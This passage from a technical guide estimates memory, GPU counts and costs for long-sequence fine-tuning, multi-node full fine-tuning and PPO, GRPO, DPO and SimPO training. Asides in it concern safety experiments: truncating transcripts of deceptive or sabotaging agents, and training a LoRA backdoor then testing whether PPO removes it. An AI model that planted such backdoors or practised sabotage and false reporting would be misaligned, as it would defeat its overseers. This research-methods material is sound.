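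If GPU memory is still short, the checkpointed layer inputs can be moved to CPU memory until the backward pass, though the GPU then spends some time on transfers. Ghadia and colleagues found that keeping every seventh layer's inputs on the GPU sped up training by 2.8% at 128K tokens but made no measurable difference at longer lengths, where attention takes up most of the time. For a large model, CPU memory can run out first. In *Arctic Long Sequence Training*, Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2025) calculate that a 3-million-token sequence on a 70B Llama, split over 32 GPUs, needs 915 GiB of CPU memory in each eight-GPU server.

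Tiled feed-forward computation reduces the memory needed for the layer being computed. The feed-forward part handles each token separately, so it can process the sequence in pieces and give the same result. Bekman and colleagues cut the working memory of one Llama-8B layer roughly tenfold with 256,000 tokens. In their tests on whole models, tiling reduced speed by about 5%. It helps little at 32,768 tokens.

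Packing helps when a dataset's examples vary in length. Ordinary batches fill shorter examples with blank tokens to match the longest one, while packing joins several examples into one sequence of a set length. The attention code must then keep the examples apart. Bekman and colleagues warn that, as of mid-2025, one standard attention option in the Hugging Face library ignored the boundaries and let each example attend to the ones before it. They also point out that packed short examples don't teach a model to handle long texts.

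With these savings, one pass of LoRA over 1,000 transcripts of 32,768 tokens takes about 1.9 H100-hours on the 8B model, or $7.60, including checkpointing and the extra attention work. The same number of tokens in short examples would cost about $2.90.

### Splitting a sequence over several GPUs

Whether adding GPUs makes room for a longer transcript depends on what is split among them. *NSP* (2026) distinguishes sharding, which splits weights, gradients and optimizer states, from sequence parallelism, which splits the tokens of one sequence. With sharding alone, each GPU still holds all the activations of its own example. With sequence parallelism over eight GPUs, each would hold 4,096 tokens of the example transcript and an eighth of its activations.

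Attention is hard to split across GPUs because each token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In Ulysses, one of the two main methods, each GPU swaps its piece of the sequence for the full sequence on a few attention heads, computes attention for those heads, and swaps back. This works with any attention code, but it can't use more GPUs than there are heads, 32 for the 8B model. In ring attention, the other method, each GPU keeps its piece of the sequence while the keys and values pass from one GPU to the next. This avoids the limit on GPUs but requires more rounds of communication and adapted attention code. On eight H100s, Ghadia and colleagues found Ulysses 12% faster than ring attention at 128K tokens and 4% faster at 1 million. A common arrangement for several servers is to use Ulysses within each server and ring attention between them.

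The exchanges take a larger share of the time as each GPU's piece gets smaller, so the Megatron Core guide recommends pieces of about 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. Long sequences are still slow to train on with pieces of that size. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes a test on 512 GPUs with 8K tokens per GPU and 4 million tokens per step. Lengthening the sequences from 8K to 1 million tokens raised the time per step from 5.1 to 35.8 seconds, mostly because of attention.

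### The longest sequences measured

Bekman and colleagues at Snowflake tested how long a sequence these remedies allow in full fine-tuning of Llama-8B on one server with eight H100s. All their setups used checkpointing, FlashAttention and sharding, and kept optimizer states in CPU memory.

| Added remedies | Longest sequence | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32K | 17 s |
| Fused loss | 160K | 2 min 3 s |
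| Fused loss, Ulysses | 1.1M | 9 min 24 s |
| Fused loss, Ulysses, tiled feed-forward | 1.2M | 11 min 43 s |
| Fused loss, Ulysses, offloaded checkpoints | 2.4M | 43 min 30 s |
| All four | 3.7M | 1 h 47 min 35 s |

The fused loss alone increases the maximum sequence length fivefold, enough for most transcripts without splitting anything. Tiling adds little until offloading has made room for much longer sequences. Training reached 500K tokens on one H100, with the model's weights also kept in CPU memory, and 15 million tokens on 32 H100s.

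At $3.99 per GPU-hour, one training step costs about $57 at 3.7 million tokens and $947 at 15 million, so the upper limits are more a test of memory than a practical option. Bekman and colleagues checked that the loss stayed valid at these lengths, but they compared training quality with the ordinary method only at 32K tokens, where the loss curves matched almost exactly.

Two later methods handle sequences of millions of tokens. Ghadia and colleagues process a few attention heads at a time and reuse the same memory for each group, which let them train Llama 3-8B on sequences of 5 million tokens with eight H100s and 8 million with 16. Li and colleagues fit a 4-million-token sequence on a single H200 with Qwen2.5-7B. They process the sequence in chunks, recompute each chunk's activations in the backward pass and keep only the keys and values of earlier chunks, mostly in CPU memory.

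Comparisons between these systems depend heavily on which other techniques each team used. Li and colleagues list ring attention at 256K tokens on eight H200s, while Ghadia and colleagues reached 3 million tokens with it on eight H100s, probably because they combined it with tiling and offloading. Yuan and colleagues report 512K tokens on one GH200, which pairs a GPU with a large CPU memory. However, their step time rises ninefold between 128K and 256K tokens, and doubling the length of a single sequence should at most quadruple it, so their timings need checking before anyone uses them for planning.

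### How a few long examples crash a run

Peak memory depends on the largest batch, so if a dataset has thousands of short examples and a handful of very long ones, a run may work for hours and then run out of memory when it reaches a long one. Changing the seed changes the order of the examples, which moves the crash to a different step and makes it look random. Padding makes the problem worse because every example in a batch is padded to the length of the longest. If one transcript in a batch of eight has 32,768 tokens, the GPU processes 262,144 tokens, even if the other seven are short.

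Training sometimes shows problems when GPU memory is nearly full, before it crashes. Ghadia and colleagues saw training with Ulysses slow down at a peak of 71 GiB on an 80 GiB GPU because the software repeatedly failed to reserve memory and retried. When Bekman and colleagues used the last few gigabytes, the loss sometimes became NaN ("not a number"), which a researcher could easily blame on a high learning rate. They also found that PyTorch's "expandable segments" setting greatly reduced the memory lost to fragmentation, with little effect on speed.

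The cheapest precaution is to run a few steps on the longest examples before the full run. Catching out-of-memory errors and skipping those batches is a poor substitute because it silently removes the longest examples from the training data.

### What truncation does to an experiment

The easiest way to fit a long transcript into memory is to cut it off at a maximum length, but this can change what the experiment measures. Cutting the end of a reasoning trace removes the final answer and the marker that ends the output, so the model trains on reasoning that never reaches a conclusion. In an agent transcript, the end may contain the behaviour under study, such as sabotage after many harmless steps or a false report about the work. Cutting the beginning removes the instructions, so the model learns the actions without the context that prompted them. Discarding long examples tends to remove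 the hardest tasks.

In *TÜDÜM*, Bingöl and Türkoğlu (2026) trained a 27B model to reason in Turkish, using LoRA on four H200s with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Another model wrote the training examples, with its reasoning capped at 28,672 tokens. After training, the average response length on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 7,163 words to 4,202, and the average score on six benchmarks fell from 81.7 to 75.8. Bingöl and Türkoğlu think the model probably learned the shorter style of the capped examples along with the Turkish. They did not run a comparison with a higher cap, so the cap's effect can't be separated from the effects of the change of language and the other model's habits. An experiment on whether training shortens or hides a model's reasoning would have the same problem.

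In reinforcement learning, an output that reaches the maximum length before giving an answer usually earns no reward, so training pushes the model towards shorter reasoning.

Truncation is most harmful when it affects the two arms of an experiment differently. If transcripts of a deceptive agent average 40,000 tokens and those of the honest controls average 20,000, a limit of 32,768 tokens cuts mainly the deceptive ones, and any difference between the trained models may come from the missing endings. Researchers can check for this by counting the truncated examples in each arm before training. If the limit is unavoidable, they can shorten long tool outputs by the same rule in both arms, which at least preserves the instructions, the model's actions and the ending.

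## Spreading full fine-tuning of 70B to 405B models over many machines

Full fine-tuning of a 70B or 405B model needs more memory than one eight-GPU H100 server has, even with very short examples, so the run must be spread over several servers, or nodes. The GPUs spend part of their time exchanging data across nodes, so training speed also depends on the network between them.

### Splitting the training state

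In ordinary data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on its own examples, and the GPUs average their gradients after each step. The ZeRO method of Rajbhandari and colleagues removes the duplicate copies in three stages. Stage 1 splits the optimizer states, so each GPU stores and updates only its share. Stage 2 also splits the gradients, and stage 3 also splits the 16-bit weights. PyTorch's equivalent of stage 3 is FSDP (fully sharded data parallel).

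In the table, P is the number of parameters and N the number of GPUs. Memory is per GPU, before activations.

| Method | Formula (bytes) | 8B on 8 GPUs | 70B on 24 GPUs | 405B on 128 GPUs | Values sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 16P | 128 GB | 1,120 GB | 6,480 GB | 2P |
| Stage 1 | 4P + 12P/N | 44 GB | 315 GB | 1,658 GB | 2P |
| Stage 2 | 2P + 14P/N | 30 GB | 181 GB | 854 GB | 2P |
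| Stage 3 | 16P/N | 16 GB | 47 GB | 51 GB | 3P |

Models of 70B and above need stage 3 on 80 GB GPUs. Stages 1 and 2 keep all the 16-bit weights on every GPU, so these models don't fit, however many GPUs there are.

*The Big Send-off* (2025) describes the two kinds of exchange that Stage 3 needs. In an all-gather, the GPUs collect a layer's full weights from one another just before computing the layer, then discard them afterward. This happens once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. A reduce-scatter then adds up the gradients and sends each GPU only the part it is responsible for. The two all-gathers and the reduce-scatter each move about P values, for a total of about 3P, compared with 2P for ordinary data parallelism.

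### From memory to a node count

Sharding leaves activations whole, so they have to come off the memory of each GPU before the division:

$$N \geq \frac{1.3 \times 16P}{M - A}$$

M is the memory of one GPU, A is the activation memory for the examples on that GPU, and 1.3 is the safety margin recommended earlier. The result is then rounded up to the next multiple of eight, since providers usually rent whole nodes for this kind of work.

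The next table applies the formula to one billion training tokens on H100s. It assumes each GPU processes one 4,096-token example at a time, with activation checkpointing and a fused loss.

| | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, gradients and optimizer states | 1,120 GB | 6,480 GB |
| H100s to hold these alone | 14 (2 nodes) | 81 (11 nodes) |
| Activations per GPU | 6.5 GB | 19 GB |
| H100s with activations and margin | 20 (3 nodes) | 139 (18 nodes) |
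| Arithmetic | 295 H100-hours | 1,700 H100-hours |
| Cost of the arithmetic at $3.99 | $1,180 | $6,800 |
| Time on the rounded-up nodes | 12 hours | 12 hours |

At this size, memory and access to a connected cluster limit a project before cost does. Many research groups could pay $6,800 for an important experiment, but far fewer can get 144 H100s on one fast network, even for half a day.

The margin may be too cautious for well-tuned software. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang, 2024) describes full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on 16 nodes with sequences of 8,192 tokens. The count used here would put 51 GB of states and 38 GB of activations on each GPU, more than an H100 can hold, so the run probably stored some of this in fewer bytes or in CPU memory. A short test can show whether 18 nodes are necessary.

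### Checking the network

GPUs exchange data much faster inside a server than between servers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster of NVIDIA's newer GB300 machines, where each GPU has 900 GB/s of bandwidth each way inside a 72-GPU rack (1.8 TB/s counting both directions). Between racks, each GPU has 50 GB/s each way (400 gigabits per second), about an eighteenth as much. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a roughly tenfold gap on Huawei's Ascend hardware.

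With stage 3, a node exchanges about 6 bytes per parameter with the other nodes in each forward and backward pass, 2 bytes in each of three exchanges. For a 70B model, that is 420 GB, which a node with a 50 GB/s link for each of its eight GPUs can move in about 1.1 seconds. Each GPU needs 4.3 seconds to compute one 4,096-token example at 40% utilization. The software can fetch the next layer while the GPU works on the current one, so the exchanges add little time.

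If the node has only a single 100-gigabit connection, the same exchange takes 34 seconds, and the GPUs are idle for most of the run. The break-even point is about 1,000 tokens per GPU per pass with the eight fast links and about 32,000 with the single slow one. It is the same for 70B and 405B models, because a larger model increases the computation and the data exchanged by the same factor. Before renting, a researcher should ask for the network speed per GPU, because a provider can have enough H100s but not on a suitable network.

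Measurements on two nodes support this calculation. In *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned the dense model Qwen3-32B on 1.01 billion tokens, with 2,048 tokens per GPU per pass and a fast InfiniBand network. The run took 83.7 GPU-hours on four GPUs and 84.1 on eight, both within one node, and 84.7 on 16 GPUs across two nodes. Each doubling of the GPUs nearly halved the run time, and moving from one node to two increased GPU-hours by only about 1%. Kim and colleagues warn against extending the result beyond two nodes.

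### Splitting the layers

Two other methods divide the computation of a single example over several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix, so several GPUs compute parts of the same layer and combine their results. In the version that Rajbhandari and colleagues analyse, each layer sends 12 values per token for every unit of the model's width. For one 4,096-token example on a 70B model, this is 64 GB over the 80 layers, and most of the computation can't continue until each exchange finishes. When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a 40B model over two servers this way, the GPUs reached less than 5% of their peak speed. Tensor parallelism is therefore normally used only within a node.

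Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a block of consecutive layers. As *Megatron-LM* (2019) explains, one device finishes its operations and passes the output to the next. Only the activations at the boundary cross the network, about 67 MB in each direction for the same example, so slower links are enough. The drawback is idle time, because the last group has nothing to do until the first outputs arrive. With p groups and a batch cut into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves each GPU idle for

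$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

of the time. That is 27% for four groups and eight pieces, and 9% for 32 pieces. More pieces usually mean a larger batch.

Large runs combine these methods. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) used tensor, pipeline and data parallelism together to train a 1-trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs at 52% of their peak speed.

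For safety experiments, the main reason to add tensor parallelism is to allow smaller batches. With sharding alone, every GPU needs at least one sequence per step, so 128 GPUs process at least 128 sequences. Ten million tokens packed into sequences of 8,192 tokens make 1,221 sequences, enough for fewer than ten updates. A model might then keep refusing harmful requests because it has hardly been trained, which a researcher could mistake for a successful defence. If the eight GPUs in each node share one sequence through tensor parallelism, the smallest batch is 16 sequences, and the same data gives 76 updates. Teknium and colleagues concluded that future 405B runs would probably need tensor parallelism to avoid overly large batches.

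### What published runs used

The Hermes models from the AI company Nous Research have the best-documented full fine-tuning runs of this size. Teknium and colleagues trained Hermes 3 with four passes over about 390 million tokens. A year later, *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) described runs on 56 billion tokens, again starting from Llama 3.1 at 70B and 405B. The table compares these and the Qwen3-32B run with the standard estimate for H100s at 40% utilization. The costs shown for the actual runs are the published GPU-hours multiplied by Together AI's current on-demand prices, so they are not what the teams paid.

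| Run | GPUs | Tokens | Published GPU-hours | Estimated cost | Actual GPU-hours at current prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 70B | 48 H100s | 1.56B | 648 | $1,840 | $2,590 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 128 H100s | 1.56B | 2,086 | $10,600 | $8,320 |
| Hermes 4 70B | 192 B200s | 56B | 12,864 | $65,900 | $119,500 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 192 B200s | 56B | 71,616 | $381,000 | $665,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 B300s | 1.01B | 85 | $560 | $970 |

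The three runs on newer chips cost about 1.8 times the estimate. The B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations a second, and the two Hermes 4 runs used 23% of it. The Qwen run on B300s stayed below 30% utilization. Newer GPUs are faster but cost more per hour, so low utilization cancels the advantage.

The Hermes 3 runs are harder to explain, because the 70B run reached 28% utilization and the 405B run reached 51%. If the 405B run also recomputed activations, as the memory count suggests, its GPUs ran at about 68% of peak, which is unusually high. Hermes 4 405B needed almost as many B200-hours per billion tokens as Hermes 3 405B needed H100-hours, although a B200 has more than twice the peak speed of an H100. A first-time user should budget for about twice the estimate and not count on matching the Hermes 3 405B result.

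Reinforcement learning at this size costs much more. *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, trained Tülu 3 405B. After supervised fine-tuning and preference training, Ai2 used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. This last stage used 256 GPUs in 32 nodes, 240 for training and 16 for generating answers. Each round took about 550 seconds to generate answers, 25 seconds to copy the new weights to the generating GPUs, and 1,500 seconds to train. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, a round costs about $590 if these steps run one after another, or $430 if generation overlaps with training.

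Ai2 did not publish total GPU-hours or cost. The team could test few training settings and stopped when it ran out of compute, although the mathematics score was still improving. To save computation, it used an 8B value model (the second trained model, which predicts future reward). A value model as large as the policy would have needed another 6,480 GB for its training state.

### Failed runs, checkpoints and evaluation

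Published GPU-hours often cover only the run that succeeded. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) states that its figures exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations (comparison runs that change one part of the method). This excluded work can easily cost more than the final run for a team without a working setup.

The Qwen3-32B project had one such failure. Its examples varied in length, so one GPU received slightly less text than the others and finished seven steps early. It began saving the model while the other 15 were still waiting to combine gradients, and all 16 hung for three hours. The project also lost five hours of training because the software saved only at the end of the pass. Kim and colleagues put the total at about 130 GPU-hours, which is $1,500 at the current B300 price and more than the successful run cost.

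GPU utilization read 100% throughout the hang because the monitoring tool counts waiting for other GPUs as activity. Power draw was a better warning sign, falling from around 1,000 watts to 190. A short test would have missed the fault because it ends long before any GPU runs out of data. Kim and colleagues now make every GPU stop at the same step, and they run a three-second check before each launch.

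Hardware failures are a smaller risk for short runs. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that the BLOOM project lost one or two GPUs a week on a 384-GPU cluster, or one per 32,000 to 65,000 GPU-hours. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs failed every 7.9 hours on average, or once per 8,100 GPU-hours. At these rates, a run of 1,700 GPU-hours has a 3% to 19% chance of at least one failure, while a run that uses as many GPU-hours as Hermes 4 405B did would average between one and nine.

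A single failed GPU stops the whole job. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that its 65B model was trained on 60 nodes with four spares, and that the job was restarted from the latest checkpoint after each failure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining, with more than 90% of the time still spent on useful training. Small teams rarely have spare nodes or automatic restarts. If a job on 144 H100s fails and nobody notices for eight hours, the idle GPUs cost about $4,600.

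Frequent checkpoints limit the work lost to a failure but need a lot of storage. To resume exactly, a run needs its optimizer states, which take 840 GB at 70B and 4,860 GB at 405B. Together AI's *Pricing* lists shared storage at $0.16 per GiB per month, so one full 405B checkpoint costs about $720 a month, and storing ten for a month costs more than the compute for training on a billion tokens. It makes sense to keep only the latest full checkpoint and store earlier ones as 16-bit weights, which take a sixth of the space. Restarting from weights alone also works but resets Adam's running averages. If only one arm of an experiment restarts this way, the two arms no longer receive the same training.

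Saving the model also takes time. In the Qwen run, one GPU gathered and wrote a 62 GB file in about two minutes while the rest waited. At that speed, the weights of a 405B model would take 26 minutes to save, at a cost of over $220 on 128 H100s. Software that lets every GPU write its own part avoids most of this delay.

Evaluation needs its own GPUs. A 405B model at 16 bits doesn't fit on one H100 node, so Teknium and colleagues evaluated Hermes 3 405B at 8 bits, which halves the memory to 405 GB. The 8-bit model fits on one node, which costs about $32 an hour, but it differs slightly from the trained model.

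### Minimum rentals and offloading

A minimum reservation can cost more than the computation itself. Together AI's shortest reservation is three days, which costs $34,000 for 128 H100s, but fine-tuning a 405B model on a billion tokens takes only about 13 hours on them. The team can use the other 59 hours if it has control runs and repeats ready to start. On-demand rental avoids the minimum, but large connected clusters are often unavailable at short notice.

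Offloading reduces the number of GPUs needed, but Teknium and colleagues found that training the 405B model still required at least seven nodes and was an estimated 45% less efficient. At that speed, training on a billion tokens would take about 55 hours on 56 H100s and cost $12,400 on demand, almost twice the estimate without offloading. Under the three-day minimum for reservations, however, offloading is cheaper because the job fits within a 56-GPU reservation for $14,900, less than half the price of reserving 128 GPUs.

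The newer offloading software makes full fine-tuning of a 70B model practical on a single node with enough CPU memory. Eight H100s at 40% utilization would take 37 hours to train on a billion tokens, and the cost would stay near $1,180. A single node is probably the best starting point for a small group because it needs no inter-node network and is much easier to rent than three connected nodes.

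### Which dense models remain in use

Most new large open-weight models are MoE, so full fine-tuning of very large dense models now mostly involves Llama. In 2025, Hermes 4 still used Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. The largest dense model on Together AI's fine-tuning list in November 2026 is Llama 3.3 70B. Newer dense models on the list, such as Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B, are less than half that size. Llama 3.1 405B is not on the list, so researchers who want to train it need to use another provider or set up their own cluster.

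The newer dense models are much easier to train in full. A 31B model needs 496 GB for its training state, or about 645 GB with the margin, and fits on one node of eight H200s with 60 GB per GPU left for activations. At 40% utilization, training on a billion tokens takes about 16 hours and costs $780. A model of around 30B avoids the need for multiple nodes, if the experiment doesn't depend on the larger size or on comparison with earlier Llama results.

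## Choosing between PPO, DPO and reference-free preference training

The memory counts so far assume that the GPUs hold one model. Preference training and reinforcement learning can need up to four at once, so the choice of method can more than double the memory an experiment needs. The choice can also change the result, because some methods train on the model's own answers and others on a fixed dataset.

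### Which models each method holds

PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses four models. The policy writes an answer, and a reward model, trained beforehand on ranked pairs of answers, scores it. PPO deducts a penalty that grows as the policy's probabilities drift from the reference model's. The value model predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. PPO then makes tokens more likely if they led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if they led to less. It trains the policy and the value model and keeps the other two frozen.

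GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, give the advantage of answer i, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

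where r_i is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose 4 of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

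DPO (direct preference optimization) trains directly on the ranked pairs, so it needs only the policy and a reference model. SimPO and ORPO need only the policy. The table's memory figures include 16 bytes for each trained parameter and 2 bytes for each frozen one, but exclude activations.

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Bytes per parameter | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference model | 36 | 288 GB |
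| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 20 | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a checking program | Policy | Reference model | 18 | 144 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 18 | 144 GB |
| SimPO, ORPO | Policy | None | 16 | 128 GB |

The PPO figure assumes four models of equal size, but the reward and value models can be smaller, as in Ai2's 405B run. Some GRPO runs omit the drift penalty and so don't need the reference model, which reduces their memory use to 128 GB.

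With the usual 30% margin and not counting activations, PPO on the 8B model needs five H100s, while DPO and the reference-free methods each need three. At 70B, PPO needs six eight-GPU nodes and the other methods each need three. Dropping the reference model therefore often saves memory without reducing the number of GPUs needed.

### Where the reference model enters the loss

PPO looks for the policy with the highest average reward after the drift penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization*, the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, avoids the search by using a formula for the best policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes it as

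$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y an answer, r its reward and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the reference model gives the answer. β sets the strength of the drift penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term in Z(x). This term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. What remains is how far training has moved each answer's log-probability:

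$$d(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

where π_θ is the policy. The loss for a pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's rises under the policy, relative to the same ratio under the reference model.

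Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace d(y), the only place where the reference model enters, by the policy's average log-probability per token:

$$a(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a(y_w) - a(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big)$$

|y| is the length of an answer in tokens, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win. Here β only scales the difference. ORPO also does without a reference model. It adds a term comparing the odds of the two answers to the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred one.

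### One base model with several adapters

LoRA removes most of the difference in memory. The policy is the frozen base model plus an adapter, so switching the adapter off gives the reference model without loading a second copy. DPO on the 8B model then takes 17 GB before activations, the same as supervised fine-tuning or SimPO.

PPO can also use one shared base model, with one adapter for the policy and another for the value model. At rank 32, each trained adapter takes 1.3 GB. Four separate copies of the base model and the two adapters would take 67 GB, while one shared copy and the two adapters take about 19 GB.

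Measurements support this estimate. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO with LoRA on Llama 7B, using 80 GB A100s. The models took 53.2 GB with four separate copies and 15.9 GB with one shared base, a version they call Hydra-PPO. The freed memory let them process four examples at a time instead of one, which cut the time per example from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds. Their figure of 112 GB for the models in full PPO is only a scaled-up estimate, and it is less than half of what 36 bytes per parameter would give.

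Sharing weights saves memory but can make results worse. Santacroce and colleagues also tried a single adapter for the policy and the value model, which saved another 1.6 GB. The average win rate against the other methods, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 55.5% to 46.5%, below the 48.6% of supervised fine-tuning. On a 1.3B model, sharing the base model gave worse results than using separate copies, even with separate adapters. Hydra-PPO also requires ranked pairs from the start, because its base model must be trained both to write answers and to score them.

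Another problem arises when the starting policy is itself a LoRA model. Suppose a researcher trains a backdoor into a model with one adapter, then runs PPO to see whether the backdoor survives. Switching off every adapter gives a reference model without the backdoor, so the drift penalty helps to remove the backdoor. The researcher can avoid this by merging the first adapter into the base model, or by keeping it frozen and active and switching off only the new adapter when computing the reference.

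### Savings that keep the same loss

DPO can also avoid keeping the reference model in memory during full fine-tuning. Its dataset is fixed, so the reference model's probabilities for each answer never change. The software can compute them before training, store two numbers per pair and unload the reference model. This reduces memory to 128 GB, the same as for SimPO, and saves time in runs with several epochs. The stored numbers become invalid if the researcher changes the prompt format or truncates the answers differently. PPO and GRPO can't compute these probabilities before training because the policy generates the answers during training.

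Activations are a separate problem, because ordinary DPO code processes both answers of a pair together. For two transcripts of 32,768 tokens, this doubles the activation memory worked out earlier. The gradient of the DPO loss shows how to separate them:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\right]$$

where m is the whole expression inside σ in the loss. The gradients of the two answers are separate except for their shared weight σ(−m). The software can first compute the rejected answer's probability without storing activations, then process the preferred answer forward and backward, and finally do the same for the rejected one. This roughly halves activation memory and adds one forward pass over the rejected answers, about an eighth more arithmetic in full fine-tuning.

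### Measured memory and time

In full fine-tuning, SimPO skips the reference model's forward pass, which accounts for 2 of DPO's 8 operations per parameter per token. This saves 25% of the arithmetic and 11% of the memory, excluding activations. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight H100s, SimPO used about 20% less time and 10% less memory than DPO. They note that DPO could use as little memory as SimPO if the software ran the reference model's passes separately.

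DPO also processes two answers per prompt, so it takes much longer than supervised fine-tuning on the same number of prompts. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that three epochs of LoRA on one H100 take 11.0 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 32.6 hours for DPO. At $3.99 an hour, those runs would cost $44 and $130.

Together AI charges $0.34 per million tokens for supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B and $0.84 for DPO, about 2.5 times as much. The extra pass through the reference model would account for a DPO price only 1.3 to 1.5 times the supervised price.

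PPO and GRPO, unlike DPO, must also generate text during training, and this usually takes most of the time. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B that took 152 GPU-hours on eight H200s, or about $910 at Together AI's on-demand price. Each step used 512 answers, and memory peaked at 88.9 GiB per GPU, so the same settings would not fit on H100s.

Measured memory can be misleading when software settings differ. In *OR Else* (2026), GRPO used about 4 GB and PPO 5.5 to 6 GB, but the GRPO runs kept the reward model in CPU memory and generated shorter answers. The paper warns against treating the gap as an advantage of GRPO.

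### When a value model pays for itself

GRPO needs less memory than PPO but can cost more. It compares a few answers to estimate which ones to encourage, and this estimate is noisy. PPO's value model reduces the noise but introduces its own errors. Larger batches average out the noise but not the value model's errors.

Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on a 4B model trained to solve tasks in a computer terminal. With 128 or 512 rollouts per update, PPO scored up to 5.9 points higher than GRPO. With 2,048 rollouts, their scores were level, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less compute. PPO with 128 rollouts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the compute, 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At $3.99 per GPU-hour, that saves about $1,000.

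PPO therefore remains an option for a group with a small budget. However, the result comes from one training seed, and the value model had access to the tests that graded each task. A value model without that access might help less.

### Whether PPO and DPO give the same result

The original DPO paper reports results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, object that a fixed dataset leaves too much of the model's behaviour unconstrained. In their example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never gives the third. The dataset shows only that the first answer is better than the second. DPO reaches its lowest loss once the second answer's probability is zero, even if the policy gives the third answer 90% of the time. PPO's drift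 penalty prevents this because it applies to whatever the policy writes.

In their experiments on Llama 2 7B, starting from a model trained on general instructions, PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. Much of the gap came from the data. Supervised training on the dataset's safe answers raised DPO to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Iterative DPO, which generates new answers with the current policy and ranks them before each round, reached 99.9%, but its answers were less helpful than PPO's.

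PPO still outperformed DPO on competitive programming problems. A 34B model solved 22.4% of the test problems with PPO, 3.2% with iterative DPO, and none with DPO, compared with 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone. But PPO needed careful tuning. On another programming benchmark, an untuned version with a small batch cut the success rate on easy problems from 38.6% to 18.0%.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller gap for a 13B model trained with both methods on the same five datasets. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across all benchmarks. It was 2.3 points ahead on safety and 2.5 behind on truthfulness. The safety lead comes almost entirely from one dataset of chatbot conversations, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, DPO's average safety score was slightly higher. The choice of data mattered far more than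 the choice of algorithm, as DPO's overall average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such differences to how well the data covers the answers the policy might give. It recommends PPO when coverage is poor and the budget allows 4 to 8 times the training cost. DPO is a reasonable choice for ordinary preference training with broad, clean data, especially if the researcher generates the answers with the starting model.

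The same source recommends SimPO as the default for most users, but results vary with model size. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO scored up to 6.4 points higher than DPO on a chat benchmark with 7B to 9B models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on school mathematics problems, where SimPO scored 10 points below DPO at 1.5B and 2 points above it at 7B. None of the 20 versions of the DPO loss tested at 1.5B was significantly better than the original.

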